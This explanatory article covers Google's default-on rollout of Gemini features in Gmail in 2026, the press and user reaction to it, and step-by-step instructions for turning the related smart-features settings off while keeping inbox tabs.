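# Gemini in Gmail: the response to its default-on launch in January 2026 and how to turn it off

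## What did Google add to Gmail in January 2026, and who received it?

On 8 January 2026 Google announced new Gmail features built on Gemini, the name of both its family of AI models and its AI assistant. The features summarise long email threads, answer questions about what is in an inbox and help with writing. Another, which was still in testing at the time, turns the inbox into a list of tasks and topics. In the United States Google turned nearly all of the features on by default, though users could opt out.

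"Active" meant different things for different features, though. In its announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google promised a "personal, proactive inbox assistant". For some features, Gemini processes a message and Gmail displays the resulting text before anyone asks for it. Others run only when someone clicks a button.

### What each feature does

Google uses the name AI Overview for two things in Gmail. The more visible one is a summary of a thread. When someone opens a conversation with dozens of replies, Gemini automatically condenses it into a few key points, which Gmail shows above the messages. According to Google's April 2026 help page, *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, the reader can minimise the summary box, which then stays collapsed above that thread. If Gmail has not produced a summary, it offers a "Summarize this email" button. On phones and iPads,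 the box can also show a task and its deadline from the thread, with a button for setting a reminder.

Google introduced automatic summaries in May 2025 as "summary cards", in English, for paying subscribers and organisations (Google, 2025). In January 2026, users in the United States who didn't pay began to get them too.

The other AI Overview appears in search. A user types a question into Gmail's search bar, such as who quoted for the bathroom renovation last year, and Gemini writes an answer above the usual list of results. According to Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, Gmail first finds the most relevant emails, and Gemini then generates the answer from them. The answer includes citations to the threads it is based on, as 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox* reported at the launch. An overview usually appears in response to a question, but a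 descriptive phrase can also trigger one, so a person who only wanted a list of emails may get a paragraph from Gemini above it. Search operators such as "from:" prevent that.

Help Me Write is the clearest example of a feature that runs only when the user asks for it. The user clicks a button and types a short instruction, and Gemini drafts an email. It can also rewrite an existing draft. Munis (2026) noted in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* that Google had previously charged for the feature.

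Suggested Replies fall somewhere in between, because they appear unasked but the user has to click to use one. They replace Smart Replies, the one-click responses that Gmail already offered under a message, with longer ones that draw on the conversation and imitate the user's own style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail offers an answer that the user can edit before sending. Blake Barnes, who heads the Gmail product, told reporters in a call that Munis covered that "AI securely analyzes your past emails", and listed greetings, sign-offs and "what's going on in your life" among the things it picks up.

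Proofread checks a draft for grammar, tone and style. It underlines passages and suggests changes, such as a simpler sentence or a better word. This goes further than Gmail's earlier spelling correction. 9to5Google reported that Proofread would launch first on the web version of Gmail.

AI Inbox is the most ambitious of the six, but hardly anyone had it in January. It is a separate view, listed above the ordinary inbox in Gmail's side menu. One part suggests to-dos, such as a bill to pay, each with a link to the original email. Another groups topics worth knowing about that need no immediate action. To decide what matters, Gemini considers whom the user often writes to, who is in their contacts, and what relationships it can infer from messages. In the Oman Observer's *AI in gmail. Here's what to know* (2026), a New York Times reviewer who tried AI Inbox in January reported that it found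 two tasks in an inbox full of marketing: replying to a preschool about a daughter's enrolment and filling in a questionnaire for her paediatrician.

### Free, paid and on by default

In January, Google reserved some of the features for people who paid for Google AI Pro or the more expensive Google AI Ultra. The New York Times explainer in the Oman Observer put the starting price at $20 a month. It also said that every feature except the unreleased AI Inbox was on by default, and that users who did not want them had to opt out.

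| Feature | Cost in January 2026 | Status at launch | On by default? | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview thread summaries | Free | Rolling out in the US | Yes | Opening a long thread |
| AI Overview answers in search | Pro or Ultra plan | Rolling out in the US | Yes, for subscribers | Typing a question or phrase in the search bar |
| Help Me Write | Free | Rolling out in the US | Yes | Clicking the button and giving an instruction |
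| Suggested Replies | Free | Rolling out in the US | Yes | Opening a thread; the user chooses whether to use one |
| Proofread | Pro or Ultra plan | Rolling out in the US | Yes, for subscribers | Writing a draft |
| AI Inbox | No public release | In testing with a small group | No | Opening the separate view |

So people without a subscription got three features by default, but only two of them displayed anything new automatically. For Help Me Write, "on by default" meant little more than that the button was there. The thread summary is the hardest to overlook because it appears above the first message.

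Some threads seem to open with a summary already in place and others with a button to request one, depending on the thread and the device. By August 2026 Google had rewritten its instructions as *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*, and the steps for a computer began with clicking "Summarize this email".

Google put these features under "smart features", its existing name, older than Gemini, for functions that use the content of a person's email and files. When Google introduced a setting for smart features in Gmail, the news site Chrome Unboxed gave as examples the tabbed inbox, which sorts mail under headings such as Promotions, Smart Compose, which offers to finish a sentence, and Smart Reply. Permission to use the data could also have effects outside Gmail, such as a restaurant reservation showing up in Google Maps. 9to5Google reported that in January 2026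 users had to turn off smart features to turn off the Gemini features. An American who had left smart features on to keep the tabs had therefore already met the condition for Gemini without making a decision about it.

### Three billion users, and how many of them got it

Google opened its announcement by saying that 3 billion users rely on Gmail, and news coverage repeated the number. 9to5Google reported it as more than 3 billion monthly active users, meaning people who use the service at least once a month. The figure covers all Gmail users worldwide, not just those who received Gemini features in January.

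The last paragraph of the same post said the rollout would begin in the United States, in English, with more regions and languages "in the coming months". The Altoona Mirror (2026) correctly reported both the 3 billion users and the American start. Other outlets overstated the launch's reach. People Matters' *Google rolls out Gemini AI features in Gmail, with opt-out by default* applied the changes to all of Gmail's more than three billion users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Brings Gemini AI Features to Gmail* described the free summaries as rolling out globally, which did not happen until June. A HotHardware headline, *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026), made a milder error, since most of those users had no new decision to make yet.

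Google's wording probably contributed to the mistake. In its post, Google described the summaries as rolling out "today for everyone at no cost" several paragraphs before mentioning any country. In context, "everyone" meant people with and without a subscription, but a reporter reading quickly could easily take it to mean users worldwide.

The announcement did not include a figure for American users, so the number of people reached in January is hard to determine. It must have been less than about a ninth of Gmail's 3 billion users, since the United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants and not all of them use Gmail in English.

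Some outlets also gave a lower total for Gmail itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gmail is getting a Gemini-inspired overhaul* (2026) gave about 1.8 billion without citing a source, and in April Inquirer Technology's *Google upgrades Gmail with Gemini AI features* (2026) gave more than two billion. Google's count is better because only Google can see the accounts, but Google did not specify in its post whether it counts a person with two Gmail addresses once or twice.

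### How the features spread during 2026

The features that cost money in January still cost money on personal accounts (those that belong to an individual, not an employer or school), but which subscriptions include them, and where, has changed.

AI Inbox was the fastest of the new features to reach more users. Ubergizmo (2026) reported that Google moved it out of private testing on 1 April and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers. That was a small audience, because Ultra cost $249.99 a month, according to Li, the editor-in-chief of 9to5Google. On 19 May Google extended AI Inbox to the cheaper Pro and Plus plans in the United States and added buttons for acting on a to-do, such as drafting a response or changing a calendar entry, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users* (2026).

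In September, Kansal (2026) announced in *Tackle your to-do list with new features in our Google AI plans* that subscribers to all three plans could also find information in their inboxes by voice, a feature Google calls Gmail Live. Google extended both AI Inbox and Gmail Live to work accounts in October. Mehta (2026) confirmed in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that personal accounts still needed a subscription for either feature, and that only English speakers in the United States could use them.

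In mid-September Google released search answers to paying users worldwide who have Gmail set to English. TuttoAndroid's *Le panoramiche IA nella ricerca di Gmail sono disponibili per tutti* (2026) listed personal accounts in Europe, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan as exceptions. Google's help pages list much the same places as ones where a group of smart features is off by default. By May Google had extended Proofread to the Plus plan, but only in English and on the web.

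The free features matter more to the question of defaults because they reach people who never chose to buy anything from Google. For several months, they were free only in the United States. In May, Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* listed summaries and Help Me Write in eight languages (English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish), but people outside the United States needed a subscription to use them.

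Google lifted that restriction for summaries in June. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reported on 16 June that Google had changed a support page to list them as available worldwide on free accounts, in the same eight languages, on the web and on phones. The site's writer in India had already noticed summaries on only a few threads in a free account, so the release was gradual.

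Two days later, eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail 'AI Summaries' to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026) estimated from Gmail's 3 billion users and the eight languages that the feature could be relevant to about 1.5 billion people. The estimate is rough, since eWeek did not show how it got from the languages to the number and acknowledged that account settings would reduce the actual reach. The reduction is probably large, because many speakers of German, Italian, French and Japanese live in countries where the necessary settings are off by default. Still, June is the first time Gemini in Gmail could reasonably be said to reach free users on anything like the scale the January headlines implied.

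Google (2026) set out the terms that applied at the end of the year in a notice published on 10 November. The notice mainly extended thread summaries and Help Me Write to all work and school accounts whose users are 18 or older. It also listed personal accounts as eligible on the same terms, provided the user is an adult and has smart features in Gmail turned on, and it gave no country limit for either feature. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) describes the same terms. Google wrote that both features "will be ON by default" for end users.

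The free version of Help Me Write is more basic than the one subscribers have. Google labelled the version in its November notice "non-personalized", whereas in January it had planned to give the tool context from a user's other Google apps. A July update lets users revise a draft by typing an instruction, such as adding a deadline, but among personal accounts Google (2026) offered it only to Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers. The June and November expansions did not include Suggested Replies. According to Google's May list, personal accounts without a subscription could get them only in the United States and only in English.

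## How did the press and users respond in January 2026?

Press reaction was mixed, and several articles were much milder than their headlines. Commenters on technology forums were more hostile, although some defended the features. Nobody seems to have measured what Gmail users overall thought.

The headline of T3's *Gmail just got an era-defining Gemini update* includes the phrase "whether you like it or not", but the article makes no such complaint. Britta O'Boyle wrote that she had 500 emails to clear, three days after she last cleared them, and that the update "could take some of the heavy lifting". The "small catch" she described was that search answers and Proofread required a subscription. She did not mention that the features were on by default or that readers could turn them off. The headline is about half right, because Google switched the features on for American users without asking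 but let them turn the features off afterwards.

The Verge's headline was also more alarming than its report. In *Google is taking over your Gmail inbox with AI*, Peters (2026) thought AI Inbox "could be quite useful" if it was even somewhat good at picking out what matters. Peters had practical doubts, including that Gmail could not yet tell when a user had dealt with a task by phone. Google's Blake Barnes said there was no limit on how many to-dos it might suggest, so a long list could bring back the overload that AI Inbox was supposed to relieve.

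Other writers were openly critical. TechSpot called the launch news "that not everyone will welcome" and joked that Google must think Gmail doesn't have enough generative AI. It described AI Inbox as one more algorithm deciding what people should see. The South African site Stuff sided with people who would rather read their own emails than have a "soulless bot" do it. It also noted with some amusement that early adopters who had paid for these features wouldn't be thrilled to see Google give them away.

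The New York Times (2026) published its explainer on 15 January, and the Oman Observer reprinted it the next day. The author wrote that Google had "practically force-fed" AI to the public two years earlier, when it put AI-generated answers at the top of search results, and was now doing something similar with email. Still, the author liked two of the tools.

### What people objected to

Most complaints in articles and comment threads were that Google had turned Gemini on without asking, that software was reading private mail, that the summaries might be wrong or useless, or that Gemini was awkward to turn off.

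Complaints about consent were often mixed with complaints about quality. In ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features*, Nicole Kobie wrote that generative AI still makes mistakes, and that this is a problem when companies add it to tools "without users requesting or desiring them". On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter wrote "Who asked for help anyway?" in the thread about Google's announcement, which the site frontpage reproduces.

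Another commenter there asked how to decline. Someone answered that Google's users "don't get to decline", which was wrong. Someone else suggested not using the new features. That works for Help Me Write, but not for thread summaries, which appear automatically.

At Fortune, by contrast, Munis presented the features as Google's response to what users wanted. Abhinav Dhall, a data scientist at Monash University, saw some truth in both positions. He told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that there was "clear demand" for the features but that "AI fatigue" was also a real concern. Frequent changes, he said, could overwhelm users, especially older and long-time ones. "The issue is not AI itself, but how it is introduced," Dhall said. On this view, the same summaries would have annoyed fewer people if Google had made them opt-in.

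IBTimes UK's *Google's Gemini AI Enters Gmail* (2026) raised the privacy objection in its headline on 9 January, "Are Your Private Emails Now Being Read?" In one sense they are, since Gemini cannot summarise a thread without processing it. Barnes presented this as an advantage, saying of the search answers, "We scour every email in your inbox," according to Newser's *AI Is Coming for Your Gmail*.

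People worried more about what Google might do with their data. A Hacker News commenter asked whether Google was going to train its AI on all their email. People already suspected this because reports had spread in November 2025 that Google was doing so, and a lawsuit had accused Google of turning on Gemini features "secretly". BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* called the reports misleading. TechSpot repeated Google's assurance about training but thought many people would still dislike having an AI continuously scan their inbox.

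Others felt this objection came about twenty years too late. A reader called boris commented under Brinkmann's *Gmail is getting a full dose of Gemini AI* (2026) that free email providers "always read your emails", so nothing had really changed for privacy. Gmail used to carry ads based on the content of people's messages, and lawmakers and consumer groups objected at the time, according to an Associated Press story that WTOP (2026) carried. The commenter wanted to know instead whether the new features would be an "unavoidable annoyance", which is essentially the complaint about consent again.

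Doubts about Gemini's accuracy in Gmail were based mostly on Google's record with other AI tools. ITPro recalled that AI Overviews in Google Search had told people to glue cheese to pizza and to eat rocks, and Stuff called those overviews "confidently incorrect summaries". Briefly's *AI summaries are coming to (for?) your Gmail* reported that Wired writer Rogers, who had tried an early Gmail extension for Google's chatbot Bard in 2023, still considered the reliability of such tools "iffy".

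These reasons for suspicion are not based on tests of what Google launched in January. The comparison with web search is also fairly loose, because a thread summary draws on one conversation and is unlikely to pick up nonsense from strangers on the internet. It is probably more likely to err by leaving something out.

On 9 January a reader called James commented on Brinkmann's article that the summary roughly doubled the space an email took up on a phone. James added that it often omitted important details, such as the time of a meeting or the date of an event, so he had to scroll past it to find them in the email. This is the most specific complaint about the summaries from that month. But James wrote only a day after the launch that this had happened "lots of times", so the comment may well be about the earlier version for paying customers.

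People worried that AI Inbox would hide important emails. According to hunted.space's *Gmail in the Gemini Era* (2026), a user on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, pointed out that hiding an urgent email is much worse than promoting a trivial one, and asked what safeguards Google had built. A Hacker News commenter was doubtful because Gmail's long-standing feature for copying flight reservations into Google Calendar had never worked for them. They suspected that Google had designed that feature around American emails.

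Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne warned Information Age that if AI Inbox worked well enough for people to rely on it, many would ignore whatever it left out. McKay also expected senders to start writing "in ways that work well for AI, rather than for other people", and marketers to learn to optimise their emails for it. ITPro imagined a further step, in which one person's AI writes a message and another's reads and answers it, while the humans do little more than glance and tap.

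The last complaint was about turning the AI features off. Peters reported that doing so would also disable older tools such as spell checking, and ITPro repeated the point. In the first few days, it was also hard to find out whether users could turn the features off at all. Brinkmann wrote on 8 January that Google had not said, and several people on Hacker News were unsure too.

Articles that did give instructions named different settings. Stuff told readers to turn off "Google Workspace smart features", while the New York Times explainer told them to uncheck a box labelled "Smart features" in their account settings. On 9 January, *Google Brings Gemini AI Into Gmail, But You Can Turn It Off* (Kamel, 2026) listed both sets of controls, for computers and for phones. It appeared on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, whose local readers didn't have the features yet.

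Leaving Gmail altogether was harder still. One Hacker News commenter disliked Google's "terrible practices" but stayed because some websites reject addresses from smaller providers, including Fastmail, a paid email service. Another had tried to leave several times but found the spam filtering "utterly awful" everywhere else. A third had used Fastmail for about five years and still couldn't get relatives to write to the new address. These problems, though unrelated to Gemini, help explain why someone might dislike the features but keep the account.

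### Who liked the features

The most enthusiastic articles responded to Google's announcement and did not report any tests. On launch day, Tom's Guide's *Gmail’s biggest update in 20 years* (2026) described the update as Google's clearest attempt yet to "make your inbox work for you". Two days later, *Gmail’s Gemini makeover looks absolutely amazing* (Payne, 2026) welcomed it as a use of AI that Payne had hoped to see from Google. Both articles praised the new search because users would no longer have to hunt for old emails by keyword. In Fast Company, Wilson (2026) also called the search the "biggest and most exciting" part. M.G. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, thought AI Inbox was the key feature, since users had already seen much of the rest in some form.

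Enthusiasm based on an announcement is weak evidence that a tool is useful. For example, Tom's Guide called Proofread a "game-changer for mobile users", although Peters reported that it was launching in browsers. Neither Tom's Guide nor Payne told readers that the features were on by default or how to turn them off. Wilson mentioned that people could opt out.

The New York Times review is more informative because its author had used the tools. The author liked asking questions in the search bar, since an ordinary search for "plumber" can bring up many irrelevant messages. AI Inbox offered "respite" from a chaotic inbox, and the author expected it to be useful, especially to busy parents and office workers. The author, who writes for a living, got little help from the writing tools but thought people who struggle with words might appreciate them. The Wall Street Journal (2026) published its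 impressions of AI Inbox on 18 January.

The Times reviewer's two favourite features were not among the three that Google had given to everyone for free, and the reviewer had little use for the two of those meant for writing. One person's week with a product is weak evidence, but the review suggests that the features most people received by default were not the most impressive ones.

Some users also defended the launch. One person on Hacker News called the additions "no-brainer features" and the negative reaction there "comical". Another compared the critics to people who complain about Lego because it hurts to step on. Zuo acknowledged in *Gmail in the Gemini Era*, on Product Hunt, that summaries and auto-complete were not new, but thought AI Inbox made Gmail "feel completely different this time".

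One Hacker News commenter had already left for Fastmail and missed having AI there. They got three to five requests a day for meetings in different places, spent a lot of time going back and forth about dates, and wanted ChatGPT to do it, even if they had to pay extra. But they wanted the feature to be opt-in so that Fastmail wouldn't force it on anyone else.

A third group of articles treated the off switch as the main news. The Register's *Google pushing Gemini into Gmail, but you can turn it off* said the features would be on by default but "the good news" was that readers could disable them, and Kamel's headline made the same point. HotHardware called the tools "rather useful enhancements" as long as Google's commitment to choice and privacy was more than superficial, and added that "true anti-AI purists" should be glad they could disable them completely. For these writers, being able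 to opt out answered much of the complaint about consent, though the commenters who asked why Google hadn't offered the features as an option in the first place would probably have disagreed.

### How Google replied

Google's public answers dealt mainly with user control and AI training. It posted on X that users could opt out, and told HuffPost that it was not using people's emails to train Gemini, according to HotHardware. A spokesperson told Information Age that the company distinguishes between "the AI that helps you and the models we build for everyone". Startup Daily republished the Information Age article on 20 January as *Gmail’s new ‘AI Inbox’ wants to be an EA for your comms* (2026). IBTimes UK quoted a denial from another spokesperson, Jenny Thomson, but Thomson had made it in November, in response to the earlier reports about training.

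Barnes gave the fullest explanation in the interview that the Oman Observer carried, comparing Gmail to a building in which each user has a "private room". Barnes said that Gemini receives a question inside that room, along with a set of emails that might contain the answer, and that the data does not leave the room to train Gemini. Google also said that its employees do not look at people's emails or the questions they ask about them. The Associated Press reported a similar promise, which Google called "engineering privacy".

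The comparison addresses the worry about where data goes if one trusts Google to keep that data contained. Many people on Hacker News did not. One wrote only "Lol" after quoting the line in Google's announcement about "the privacy protections you expect from Google".

Barnes also reassured people who feared losing the ordinary list of emails, telling reporters, "Don't worry, the traditional inbox will remain available," according to TechCrunch's *Gmail debuts a personalized AI Inbox, AI Overviews in search, and more*. The reassurance was less important than it sounds because almost nobody had AI Inbox yet.

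Google did not explain in any of these statements why it had turned the features on without asking first. ITPro asked for more details on how to disable them but had received no answer by the time it published. Google responded to fears that it would misuse people's emails, but it told people who simply didn't want the features only that they could opt out in the settings.

### How large was the reaction?

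It is hard to say how users responded, because reports that many people were upset included no numbers. IBTimes UK wrote that Gemini in Gmail was "sparking public concern" and that users were questioning Google's access to private emails, but it did not say how many users or quote any of them.

Proton, a Swiss company, makes a similar claim in its guide to turning Gemini off, which says many people have been "scrambling" to do so. Proton sells a rival email service, Proton Mail, and the guide repeatedly recommends switching to it, which is a good reason to be sceptical of what Proton says about the public mood and Google's motives. There is less reason to distrust the instructions, since they cover the same settings that Kamel listed. Proton also offers an AI writing assistant as an optional extra, so it does not object to AI in email as such.

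The launch seems to have caused a modest stir among people who follow technology closely, judging by the few numbers from January. About 20 hours after someone posted Google's announcement on Hacker News, it had 61 points (roughly, reader votes) and around a hundred comments. On the same page, a story about Bose letting other developers work with its discontinued speakers had 2,315 points. On Product Hunt, Gmail's new features ranked second for the day on 9 January, with 386 upvotes and 10 comments. Brinkmann's article drew six comments from four people. Upvotes don't necessarily mean approval, since people also vote for stories that annoy them.

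The Hacker News thread is weak evidence that Gemini drove anyone away from Gmail. Many of its comments recommend other services, but most of the people who said when they left had done so two, three or five years earlier, some because they feared losing their accounts or found Gmail slow. One person did write that they were moving to Proton "as we speak". The thread is good evidence, though, that some technically skilled people already distrusted Google.

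Polls don't settle how users responded to the launch. The closest is one that Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, put to Android Authority's readers on 17 November. It asked whether they used Gemini in Gmail, and one of the four answers was "No, I want to disable it". That option usefully distinguishes people who want the features gone from people who ignore them, but the poll came ten months after the launch. In June the same site had asked readers whether they wanted AI in their inbox at all, and an early count showed only 22 votes.

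Android Authority ran a larger survey about Gemini on Android devices in general. Of the nearly 6,000 readers who took part, 26% said they ignored it, and 20% said they mostly used it to write and rewrite messages and emails. Android Authority's *Poll reveals just how conflicted you feel about Google* described readers as divided over how Google's products had changed since 2023. But people who answer a poll on an Android news site are not typical of Gmail's users, and someone who ignores Gemini on a phone may not mind a summary above an email.

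Complaints continued after January. On 3 September the privacy advocate Weinstein (2026), in *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users*, reported repeated messages from people who had found Gemini in their Gmail, insisted they had never turned it on and did not know how to turn it off. Weinstein blamed confusing pop-ups that led people to give permission by accident. This differs slightly from the January complaints because it implies that Google did ask some users for permission, but in a confusing way. Weinstein didn't say how many people had written, and people who write to a privacy advocate are likely to be unhappy about privacy.

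Google does not appear to have published the most useful figure, the share of American users who turned smart features off after 8 January, and there is no public tally of complaints. Even a low opt-out rate would be hard to interpret, because those who left the features on would include people who liked them as well as people who hadn't noticed them, couldn't find the setting or wanted to keep their spell checker.

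Even a loud protest might not have led many people to leave. The Associated Press recalled that the earlier uproar over ads in Gmail eventually died down and never stopped the service from growing quickly. The articles and comments from January 2026 show which objections people had to Gemini in Gmail, but not how many people had them.

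## How do you turn Gemini off in Gmail, and what else do you lose?

For most people with a personal account, the best way to get Gemini out of Gmail is to turn off the "Smart features in Google Workspace" switch and leave the other smart features alone. This should remove the thread summaries and Gemini's other Gmail features while keeping the inbox tabs. It also stops a few functions that people may not think of as AI, such as flights from Gmail appearing in Google Calendar.

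Google has three settings for smart features, with confusingly similar names. Turning off either of two of them removes the summaries, but they differ in what else they turn off. The January articles that sent readers to different settings may therefore all have been correct.

### The three settings

The Gmail setting is a checkbox labelled "Turn on smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet". It lets Gmail and Google's messaging and video-call apps, Chat and Meet, use a person's messages and activity to personalise what they do. Many of the features that depend on it are older than Gemini, including the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs.

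A separate setting, "Smart features in Google Workspace", covers features that work across several apps and most of what Gemini does inside them. Workspace is Google's name for Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and its other office apps, and the setting applies to free accounts too.

The "Smart features in other Google products" setting controls whether Google can use the same data outside Workspace, for example in Maps or in Wallet, Google's app for tickets and payment cards.

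Google says the three settings work independently, so turning one off doesn't change the other two. But some features require more than one. Google lists both the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting as requirements for thread summaries and for AI answers in search.

The table below combines these requirements with the lists of functions that Google gives in its guide for administrators.

| Setting | Where it is | Gemini functions that stop when it is off | Older functions that stop when it is off |
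|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail setting | Gmail only: General tab, under "Smart features" | Thread summaries, search answers, Help Me Write, chatting with Gemini in Gmail | Primary, Social and Promotions tabs; Smart Compose; Smart Reply; cards above emails for travel, packages and orders |
| Workspace setting | Gmail: General tab, under "Google Workspace smart features"; also in Calendar, Chat, Drive, Meet and Voice | Thread summaries, search answers, Help Me Write, Proofread, Suggested Replies, the Gemini side panel, Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Drive | Flights, invitations and other events from Gmail in Calendar; personalised search in apps such as Drive |
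| Other-products setting | In the same window as the Workspace setting | Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app and in Google Search | Restaurant reservations and takeaway orders in Maps; suggested tickets, passes and loyalty cards in Wallet |

Help Me Write is in two rows because Google lists drafting with Gemini under the Workspace setting, but said in its November notice that the feature also requires smart features in Gmail. The lists were still current in late 2026. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) quoted the first two from Google's help pages on 18 November. Its list for the Workspace setting has one more item, personalised recommendations of features to try, which few people are likely to miss.

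Turning off the other-products setting doesn't affect the summaries. It is for people who want to keep their restaurant bookings out of Maps or their email out of Personal Intelligence, which lets the Gemini app and Search use their personal data. With the setting off, they can still share an email with the Gemini app by sending it a screenshot.

Turning off the Gmail setting changes the inbox the most. The tabs disappear, so newsletters, receipts and social media notifications arrive in the same list as personal mail, which PiunikaWeb (2025) warned could feel overwhelming for someone who gets a lot of email. The same checkbox covers Chat and Meet, so users can't turn these features off in Gmail and keep them in those apps. Google's lists of affected features don't include spam filtering or the filters that people create themselves. Someone who loses the tabs could therefore rebuild part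 of the sorting, for example with a filter that moves newsletters out of the inbox.

It is less clear whether spell checking stops. Peters reported in January that it would, and Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* gives the same warning about spelling and grammar corrections, but PiunikaWeb wrote that spell check and autocorrect stop "in some cases". Neither tool is on Google's lists, and Google says some features with their own on and off settings remain available after a person turns off the Gmail setting. Proofread does stop, and some of the warnings may come from confusing it with the ordinary spell checker. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox also check spelling, so most people on a computer should still see their typos underlined.

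### Turning the settings off on a computer

In the web version of Gmail, all three settings are either on the same page or one click away from it. *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* (Kenney, 2026) recommends using the web version even on a phone, through a mobile browser.

The steps below follow Google's instructions and the ones Ellis published in November 2026, but they start with the Workspace setting so that someone who wants to keep the tabs can stop after step 4.

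1. Open Gmail in a browser and check that you are signed in to the account you want to change.
2. Click the gear icon at the top right, then "See all settings".
3. In the General tab, scroll down to "Google Workspace smart features" and click "Manage Workspace smart feature settings".
4. Turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace". If you don't want Google to use your email in products such as Maps and Wallet either, turn off "Smart features in other Google products" too. Click "Save".
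5. To turn off the Gmail setting as well, go back to the General tab, find "Smart features" and uncheck "Turn on smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet". In the pop-up, click "Turn off and reload".

The two switches in step 4 are shared with Calendar, Chat, Drive and Meet, and also appear in those apps' settings. Lafayette College tells its staff and students that changing them in Gmail changes them in the other apps too. So turning off the switch in Drive, perhaps to stop Gemini summarising files, also removes the summaries from Gmail.

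### Turning them off on a phone

On Android:

1. Open the Gmail app, tap the three lines at the top left, then scroll down and tap "Settings".
2. Tap the email address of the account you want to change.
3. Tap "Google Workspace smart features" and turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace". The other-products setting is on the same screen.
4. If you also want to turn off the Gmail setting, go back and uncheck "Smart features".

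On an iPhone or iPad, the settings are in a menu called "Data privacy", according to iDownloadBlog's *How to opt out and turn off all ‘smart’ AI features*:

1. Open the Gmail app and, if you have more than one account, select the one you want to change.
2. Tap the three lines at the top left, then "Settings", then "Data privacy".
3. Tap "Google Workspace smart features", turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace" and, if you like, the other-products setting. Tap "Done".
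4. If you also want to turn off the Gmail setting, turn off "Smart features" on the "Data privacy" screen.

The iPhone menu may differ between versions of the app. Make Tech Easier's *How to Disable Gemini in Gmail and Other Google Workspace Apps* gives the same steps for Android and iPhone, with the accounts listed under "Settings". Readers who can't find "Data privacy" can try tapping the account's address first.

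It is easier to pick the wrong setting on a phone, because the app shortens the Gmail setting's label to "Smart features", which looks like the main switch. A person in a hurry might well turn it off and stop there, losing the tabs along with the summaries.

### Functions with their own switches

People who are bothered by only one of the older tools don't have to touch the three settings. Engadget lists nine functions that they can turn off individually in Gmail:

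- grammar, spelling and autocorrect
- Smart Compose, and separately its personalisation, which adapts the suggestions to the user's writing style
- Smart Reply
- Nudges, which are reminders to answer an email or follow up on one
- package tracking
- desktop notifications

Desktop notifications are probably an ordinary option that happens to be on the same settings page, although Engadget jokes that Google needs AI to show a notification on a PC. On a computer, people who change Smart Compose or Smart Reply also have to scroll to the bottom of the General tab and click "Save Changes". This step is easy to miss because the Workspace window has its own "Save" button. Both phone apps also have switches for Smart Compose and Smart Reply.

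You can hide AI Inbox with a separate setting. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* gives the steps, which are to open the full settings on a computer, click the "Inbox" tab and uncheck "Show AI Inbox". Google describes this as hiding the view, so it may not stop Gemini from analysing messages in other parts of Gmail. Anyone who objects to the analysis itself would do better to turn off smart features, which AI Inbox needs to work.

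Outside Gmail, people can make Gemini less noticeable while leaving the Workspace setting on. According to Lafayette College, they can hide the Gemini bar at the bottom of every Google Docs document by opening one, clicking "Gemini" in the top menu, choosing "Bottom bar preferences" and clicking "Turn off". Google Sheets has similar preferences for suggested tables, data analysis and automatic filling of cells. These options suit someone who wants to keep Gmail events in Calendar and mostly finds Gemini annoying while writing documents.

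Gmail has no separate switch for thread summaries, and even a minimised summary takes up some space. Pluimers (2026) complained in *I want to turn off ONLY the AI Summary in Gmail* that most advice was to disable all smart features, which turns off much more than the summaries.

### How to lose the summaries and keep the tabs

Suppose an American with a free account wants to stop seeing thread summaries but relies on the Primary, Social and Promotions tabs. Only the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting matter here, which gives four combinations.

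Summaries need both settings, while tabs need only the Gmail setting. With both settings on, the default in the United States, this person gets summaries and tabs. Turning off the Gmail setting removes both features, whether or not the Workspace setting is on. Turning off only the Workspace setting removes the summaries and keeps the tabs. So this person should leave the "Smart features" section unchanged and turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace".

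Google's instructions support this. Its April 2026 guide to thread summaries told people who wanted to hide them to turn off the Workspace setting, and Google gives the same steps for removing AI answers from search. But Google later rewrote the guide, and the August version tells people who don't want summaries to "turn off smart features", without specifying which ones. Someone who followed that literally could easily uncheck the Gmail setting and lose the tabs unnecessarily.

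Reports from people who have tried it mostly agree. In Android Authority's *I hate Gemini in my Gmail* (2025), the writer disabled Gemini by turning off only the Workspace setting, and regretted losing Gmail events in Calendar but didn't mention losing any tabs. That was in March 2025, two months before Google introduced automatic summaries, so the article can't show what happens to them. Ellis, a better guide to the current features, says the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting each disable Gemini, and blames the Gmail setting for the loss of the tabs.

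Engadget recommends the same combination to readers who want to remove Gemini but keep some of Gmail's other features. Google lists the sorting of incoming mail under the Gmail setting, although one passage in Engadget's article says that disabling smart features in Workspace also stops it. That passage follows instructions to turn off all three settings, so it probably describes the effect of doing that.

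The main contrary evidence comes from Workalizer's *Taming Gemini*, which summarises a discussion in Google's Gmail Community forum. Participants recommended turning off the Workspace setting to remove the summaries and keep the tabs, but at least one user said the steps didn't work consistently. Workalizer sells software for Workspace customers and is reporting the discussion second-hand, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or whether people had changed the setting on the wrong account or not refreshed the page. It seems reasonable to expect the method to work, and to check afterwards.

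### What that choice still costs

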